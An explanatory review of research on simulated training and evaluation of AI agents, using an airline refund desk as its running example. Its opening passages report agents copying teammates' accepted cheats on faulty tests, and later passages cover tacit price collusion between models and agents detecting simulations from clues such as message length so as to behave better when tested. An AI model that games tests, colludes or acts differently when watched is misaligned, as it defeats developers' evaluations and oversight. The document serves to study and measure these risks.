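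When they worked alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

In one experiment, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, though nearly every cheat was labeled "rejected". Shared blind spots can't explain this. The agents cheated because the record showed them a method that worked on the faulty test. A developer who stores rollouts in a shared memory can therefore spread an exploit even after the reviewer has caught it.

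In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall share of cheaters after three rounds from 30% to 12%. But in smaller teams, 82% still cheated after a warning if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

The effect depends on the model. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The effect also carried over to new problems in the same conversation. When the new problem had an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier, compared with 32% if they had not.

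### Whether copies favour each other

There is some evidence that models treat partners similar to themselves differently from other partners. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar its partner was, from 0% to 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all above that.

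The models' written reasoning was mainly about their own payoff. If the partner thinks the same way, cooperating makes the partner more likely to cooperate too. That is a reason to cooperate in this game, but it is not a preference for copies.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring such a preference. GPT Sol 5.6 chose how to divide credits between itself and another agent. It valued credits for a "continuation" or "fork" of itself as highly as its own. But it did the same for an agent with similar goals, so the preference may not depend on the other agent being a copy.

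Neither study tested whether a model would accept a copy's false work. Two results from the other experiments count against deliberate favouring. When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna agents that a new agent had replaced their partner, they accepted 73% of its unverified work, the same share as when he didn't tell them. Vaid's agents copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it was recorded as a teammate's, but in only 72 of 84 when it was recorded as their own earlier attempt. Self-preference scores are consistent with a small effect of authorship, but the evidence that checkers deliberately favour each other is weak.

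### Whether mixing models helps in markets

Pricing experiments test whether different models are less able than copies of one model to sustain an arrangement that benefits them both. The models act as sellers and set prices repeatedly without exchanging messages. They count as colluding if prices stay above the competitive level.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model kept prices 22% above that level. When they replaced one copy with a 14-billion-parameter model, prices were still 21% above it. Pairing the language model with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm, reduced the excess to between 2% and 8%. Giving two copies different goals or information also reduced the excess, to 10% when one seller's goal was only immediate profit and to 7% when one had no access to its rival's past prices.

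In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed small models from four providers in markets with four sellers. Lee's scale sets competitive profit at 0 and monopoly profit at 1. Markets of Claude models scored 0.79 and markets of Gemini models 0.72, but a market with two of each scored 0.92. A market with one model from each provider scored only 0.02. Across all the markets, mixed ones averaged 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who similarly found that pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

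The sellers in these markets don't check each other's work, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges and simulators. They do show that adding a model from a second provider won't reliably break up an arrangement that both sides profit from.

### A test with known errors

A developer can measure all three routes with work whose correctness is already known. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides a small example. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh Claude sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may simply be the better reviewer.

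Planted errors have another limitation. If the agent would not have made an error itself, a copy has no particular reason to overlook it. The test should therefore include the agent's own mistakes:

1. Collect wrong refund decisions by the agent, using the database comparison to find them. Add wrong decisions by an unrelated model and a similar number of correct decisions by both.
2. Insert these cases among ordinary ones. Have a fresh copy of the agent and a different model of similar ability check them, with the same instructions and records.
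3. Hide the author in the main test, and rewrite the explanations in one style. Then repeat it with each case attributed to a copy of the checker, and again with each attributed to another model.
4. Repeat the test after the checker has received many rounds of its usual feedback, and with later checkpoints if it is being trained.

Suppose the checkers miss these shares of the errors when the author is hidden:

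| Checker | Agent's errors | Unrelated model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 60% | 35% |
| Different model | 40% | 30% |

The copy's miss rate is 25 percentage points higher on the agent's errors than on the unrelated model's errors. The different model's miss rate is also higher on the agent's errors, by 10 points, so those errors are probably harder to spot. Subtracting 10 from 25 gives an estimate of 15 points for the shared blind spot. The unrelated errors should come from a third model, because the different model would have blind spots about its own errors.

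If the copy's miss rate rises from 60% to 70% when the label names a copy as the author, the label accounts for the extra 10 points. If the rate rises to 85% after many rounds of feedback and returns to 60% when the developer clears the memory, the checker has learned to accept errors through what is stored in its memory. If the rate stays at 85% after the developer clears the memory, but the original checkpoint still misses only 60%, the change is in the weights. Every version of the test should also include correct decisions, because otherwise a checker that rejects everything would appear perfect.

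About 100 errors per checker are enough to detect a difference between miss rates of 60% and 40%. Estimating the 15-point blind spot takes roughly 300 errors from each source, because the estimate combines four rates.

Comparing repeated answers takes less work and gives a first estimate. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), two models each answer every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question. The score is the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. If one model wrongly grants a refund in three of its five answers and the other in two, six pairs share the error and 19 contain at least one error, so the score is 32%. Dividing by only the pairs in which both models are wrong would always give 100% here, because with just two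 options, refund or refuse, two wrong answers always match.

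## Checking results against real environments and real users

The last check is to run the finished agent on real tasks it didn't train on, and then with real people. Three versions of the agent should attempt the same tasks: the starting model, a copy trained in simulation and a copy trained in the real environment. If they succeed on 50%, 58% and 65% of tasks, simulated training helped, but gave only about half the benefit of real training. Without the copy trained in the real environment, a developer can't tell whether the simulator limited the agent's improvement or the tasks were hard to learn.

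Agents with the same score can also behave differently. Two agents may both handle 60% of refund requests correctly, while one looks up each reservation once and the other four times. Counting lookups, questions and refusals as well helps reveal these differences.

### Simulation with and without instructions

*Qwen-AgentWorld* includes several such tests of agents trained against a separate simulator. In one, the Qwen Team trained an agent with 35 billion parameters on simulated software tools and tested it on two benchmarks with real ones:

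| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Uncontrolled simulation | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Controlled simulation | 36.1% | 33.8% |

In the controlled runs, the simulator received instructions for each task. These could require it to return an error, split a result across several pages or leave out an intermediate result, so that the agent had to take extra steps.

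Tool Decathlon has 108 tasks, so the drop from 32.4% to 31.5% is about one task, which is too small to show that uncontrolled simulation does harm. The gain from controlled simulation on MCPMark is more convincing, at roughly 16 of 127 tasks.

The reason control helped is less clear. The team based its prompts on recordings of strong agents solving tasks with real tools, and the instructions also specified response formats and the final state that counted as success. Control therefore made the tasks harder and gave the simulator more information about the real system, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also didn't include an agent trained on the real tools.

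The choice of simulator matters too. The team trained the same kind of agent on 4,000 simulated tasks for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, calendars and files. The agent's score on QwenClawBench rose from 47.9 to 55.0 after training with the specialised simulator, but stayed at 47.8 with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model that predicts environments less accurately.

### The simulator's design in the agent's habits

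For web search, the Qwen Team did train a comparison agent with a live search engine. Both agents started from the same model and took the same test, WideSearch, whose 200 tasks involve filling in a table with information from the web. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found.

| | Before training | Trained with live search | Trained with simulated search |
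|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for table entries | 34.0% | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| Searches per run | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Page extractions per run | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

A search returns short snippets, and an extraction fetches a whole page. The team had instructed the simulator to write snippets that "tease information without fully answering", so the agent trained with it learned to fetch whole pages. The agent trained with live search learned to skip that step because live snippets often contained enough information.

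The simulation-trained agent's habit seems to have helped on WideSearch, but it also led to more tool calls, about 7.5 per run compared with 5 for the agent trained live. A developer who compared only the scores would miss this difference.

The result is weaker evidence that simulation beats live training. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps. The two agents must also have trained on different questions, because the answers to the simulated ones existed only in the simulation. A fairer test would shorten the live search engine's snippets so that both agents had to open pages. If the live agent then caught up, the simulation's advantage would have come from its incomplete snippets.

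Testing on real benchmarks shows that the overall effect of simulator training was positive, but an agent can still carry over habits from its simulator. The page-extraction habit came from an artificial feature of the simulator and persisted in the real test, although the Qwen Team argues that such tests remove the concern that an agent has merely learned its simulator's quirks. A similar habit could be wasteful at the refund desk. If the simulated booking system always left the insurance field out of the first lookup, the agent would learn to look up every reservation twice, even if the real system returned everything at once.

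### False facts and fictional worlds

A simulated search engine can also teach an agent false information about the real world. Suppose the agent must find out how long a real airline gives passengers to cancel for free. The simulator writes a page that gives the limit as 48 hours, but the real limit is 24 hours. A judge that relies on this page rewards the answer "48 hours", and training makes that answer more likely. Masking the search results doesn't prevent this, because the agent repeats the figure in its own reasoning and answer. It may later give the same answer without searching.

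The Qwen Team's solution was to train on fictional worlds. It built 1,000 of them, each around a database of 300 to 500 invented rows. A program queries the database to get the correct answer, and a language model writes a question to match. One world contains a ranking of smartphones in 2029, with real brands but invented phones. Automatic checks are meant to ensure that the invented facts follow realistic patterns but can't be found by a real search.

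Because the facts are invented, the agent has to search rather than answer from memory, and the facts it learns don't displace any true ones. The skills still transferred to real search, as the WideSearch scores show. A much stronger agent with 397 billion parameters also improved, but only from 70.1% to 74.0%.

Fictional worlds probably reduce the risk of false beliefs, but the search scores don't measure that risk. An agent might still treat an invented phone as a real product after training, especially when the brand is real. A developer can check for this by asking the agent the same factual questions, without tools, before and after training.

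For the refund desk, a developer could invent airlines with different policies, such as a 36-hour cancellation period or a fare that allows one free change. The agent would then have to read the policy it was given. The final test would use the real airline's policy and a copy of its booking system.

### Simulated search tested on Google

*ZeroSearch* compares simulated and real search more broadly. Its simulator is a frozen model that writes five short documents for each query. A word in the prompt specifies whether the documents should be "useful" or "noisy". The prompt also includes the original question and its correct answer, so the simulator doesn't depend on its own memory for the answer.

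As training goes on, noisy documents become more common. At step i of m, their probability is

pᵢ = p_start + (p_end − p_start) · (4^(i/m) − 1)/3

Halfway through training, 4^(1/2) = 2, so the probability has made only a third of its total increase. The rest comes later, after the agent has learned the basic procedure.

All the agents used Google in the final test. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions for agents that started from the same three-billion-parameter model.

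| Search engine in training | Accuracy with Google |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8.8% |
| Prompted simulator, 14 billion parameters | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 3 billion | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7 billion | 33.5% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14 billion | 34.5% |
| Google | 32.8% |

Training with the largest fine-tuned simulator also beat training with Google for the other five starting models, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. These differences are small but all in the same direction, so simulated search was at least a good substitute on these questions.

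The advantage may come from control over the documents rather than realism. When half the documents were noisy throughout training, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 32.6%, slightly below the result for Google. A Llama model trained with a constant level of noise still did slightly better than one trained with Google. Developers could try a similar progression by gradually adding irrelevant pages to real search results.

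These questions have short, known answers, which are used both to calculate the reward and to write the useful documents. A simulated booking system would need an equivalent, such as the customer's real record. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly protect against other false statements in the simulated documents.

### A gain on one benchmark and a loss on another

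Li and colleagues trained an agent in two simulated stages, a method they call Simia. First, GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote 90,000 complete customer-service conversations based on about 5,000 examples, and the agent learned to imitate the assistant's side. The researchers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, using o4-mini to write the tool results and grade the outcome.

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, imitation. On the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 23.8% to 49.3% after imitation and to 51.0% after reinforcement learning.

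One study compared reinforcement learning in simulated and real environments on OfficeBench, a set of tasks that involve applications such as email and calendars. It trained a Qwen2.5 agent with seven billion parameters on tasks that used one application, then tested it on tasks that used two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
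| Followed by practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Followed by practice in simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave more helpful feedback than the real software. When an agent failed to schedule a meeting, the real software returned a fixed error message, while the simulator explained that the time overlapped with a lunch break. The simulator also graded the work, so a difference in grading could have contributed. In either case, the agent may have learned more from a less realistic environment.

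The comparison by Xu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows why a developer should also test skills outside the training tasks. The table breaks down the scores of their eight-billion-parameter Simia model:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Simia model |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 41.2% | 49.3% |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 20.8% | 15.1% |
| τ²-Bench, average | 30.0% | 38.5% |
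| BFCL, multi-turn tasks | 42.1% | 1.5% |
| BFCL, cases where no tool is relevant | 79.6% | 86.5% |
| BFCL, overall | 44.04% | 19.78% |

The fall on BFCL is a loss only if the Simia model started from Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues call the model "Simulator-8B" and cite Li and colleagues, who trained eight-billion-parameter models from both Qwen3 and Llama. In Li and colleagues' τ²-Bench results, the only model of this size that also went through reinforcement learning started from Qwen3-8B. The model in the table averages 50.2% on airline and retail, which is close to the Qwen versions in the original study and far above the Llama version's 36.2%. The Simia model therefore very probably started from Qwen3-8B, and the 24-point loss on BFCL looks real.

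The Simia training data covered airline and retail, where the model improved, but not telecom. The BFCL results suggest that the model now makes fewer valid tool calls, which would lower its score when a tool is needed and raise it when no tool should be called.

The narrow imitation data seem a more likely cause than simulation itself, since Xu and colleagues' self-simulating agent scored 46.0% on BFCL. *Agent World Model* (2026) trains agents in 1,000 varied environments built from code and databases. Its eight-billion-parameter model kept its BFCL score, at 44.3%, but gained only 1.2 points on τ²-Bench.

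The size of Simia's gain also depends on who measured the starting model. Li and colleagues report 23.8% for Qwen3-8B on airline and retail, while Xu and colleagues' figures average 34.6%. The gain is about 27 points by the first measurement and 16 by the second. A developer should rerun the starting model under the same settings as the trained agent instead of copying a published score.

### Replacing the simulated customer with people

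A copy of a booking system can test an agent's tool calls, but testing how the agent handles real customers requires people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people, who worked through the benchmark's 165 tasks in three separate groups. It also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

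The study combines six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100:

index = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

The four D scores compare customers' communication style, how they share information, how they express and resolve uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, with tasks grouped by difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

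Each D score averages several measures of the form 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H), where M is the model's value and H is the human one. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. That measure is therefore 100 × 2 × 1.0/30.0, or about 7 out of 100.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another. DeepSeek came close to people in how it reacted to problems (87.6 against 93.5) but not in communication style (45.1 against 87.4). An overall index can therefore hide the difference that matters most for a particular agent.

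Simulated customers generally made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of people and up to 77.8% of simulated customers. They tended to give all their details at once and stay polite after mistakes. At the refund desk, a simulated customer might begin with her reservation number, purchase date and insurance status, while a real one might write only "need a refund".

Prompting the model to behave more like a human didn't solve the problem. In a small test of 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings lowered GPT-5-mini's index from 70.9 to 64.6. Some behaviours became more realistic and others less so.

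Simulated customers were also unreliable judges. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. Training may help, since the trained simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* matched human judgements better than prompted ones did.

People's judgements also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic reward. They considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. A developer needs the database check to see whether the agent followed the policy, because customers may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids or unhappy with a correct refusal. The developer also needs customer ratings to learn how the agent treated the customer.

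The participants were role-playing, mostly spoke English and lived in the US, so an airline's real customers could differ from them too. The study recommends broad testing with simulators and a smaller human test that covers easy and hard tasks in every domain. Roughly 160 conversations with people and 160 with simulators would be needed to reliably detect the study's 14-point gap between people and the easiest simulators. The human test should also include at least two versions of the agent, to check whether people and simulators rank them the same way.

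### Which simulated user prepares an agent for people

Researchers can also judge a simulator by how well the agents trained with it work with people. Suh and colleagues tested this with 283 participants, who wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at every turn, for at least five turns.

The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one. On WildBench, language models were the judges.

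| Simulated user in training | WildBench | Human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 59.9% | not tested |
| Model told to play a user with a given personality | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing user made no clear difference to people, but training with the fine-tuned user did. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the one trained with the basic user. Everything else about the training was the same, so this is good evidence that the choice of simulated user matters.

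WildBench ranked the assistants in the same order but showed larger gains. It draws on a separate part of the conversation collection used to fine-tune the simulated user, and it includes many kinds of tasks besides writing. The human result is therefore a better guide to the size of the benefit for writing.

Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't produce a significantly better assistant. But when the user simulator was fine-tuned, increasing its size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 67.9% to 75.0%. A larger model may write more fluently without behaving more like a person, while fine-tuning gives it real behaviour to learn from.

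The benefit was greatest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The refund desk lies somewhere between these two groups, because the policy determines the right decision but the agent often has to get the facts from a customer who doesn't volunteer them.

Fine-tuning a model on real chats won't necessarily help it simulate customers. UserLM-8B, which was fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots, scored only 62.0 on the τ-bench index, below many general models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* attributes the low scores of such specialised models partly to difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. A simulated customer has to stick to a particular reservation and goal, which matters less in open-ended chat. An airline would do better to fine-tune on its own customer conversations and keep some for testing.

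### Safety tests in simulated worlds

Developers also use simulated worlds to look for dangerous behaviour, because an agent can try to delete files or move money there without doing damage. In an LM-emulated sandbox, a language model writes the results of the agent's tool calls. Xu and colleagues cite Ruan and colleagues (2024), who used such a sandbox to identify risks from agents. In an automated audit, a second model invents the tool outputs but also plays the user and steers the conversation towards a situation in which the agent might misbehave. A judge then reads the transcript.

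The simulator errors that *EnvSimBench* found can make these tests too alarming or too reassuring. If the simulator fails to record a refund, the agent may pay it twice, which it might not have done on the real system. A simulator that enforces a rule the real software lacks can hide a real danger.

An invented tool output doesn't always invalidate a finding. If the agent reads that a customer's account is unprotected, believes the situation is real, and takes money from the account, it still chose to do so. The rate of such behaviour is harder to interpret, because auditors create situations that may be rare in normal use. Replaying the tool calls on a coded copy of the environment can show whether the harmful action would have succeeded.

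A model may also notice that it is in a simulation and behave better than it would with real customers. One clue is message length. Suppose a customer sends ten messages and none is short. Using the figures for people and GPT-4o, and treating the messages as independent, this would happen with 0.71¹⁰ ≈ 3% of people and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of simulated customers. If half of all customers were simulated, the probability that this one was simulated would be about 97%. The true figure would be lower, because some people always write at length and so their messages aren't independent. But an agent could combine this clue with others, such as unusual politeness or contradictory tool results.

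To measure how well a model recognizes simulations, a developer can show it real and simulated conversations and ask which are real. Both kinds are necessary because a model that calls everything a test would otherwise appear to detect every simulation. The developer can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

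Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of simulated conversations. In 40% of the conversations it remarks that the situation isn't real, and it never misbehaves in those. Its rate in the other 60% is then 0.02/0.60, or 3.3%. This may be closer to its behaviour with real customers, but the two groups of conversations could differ in other ways. A stronger test gives the agent the same decision twice, once in an obviously artificial conversation and once in a continuation of a real, anonymised one, with tools that run on a software copy of the real system. If the agent misbehaves more often in the realistic version, the developer shouldn't rely on the lower rate from the artificial one.
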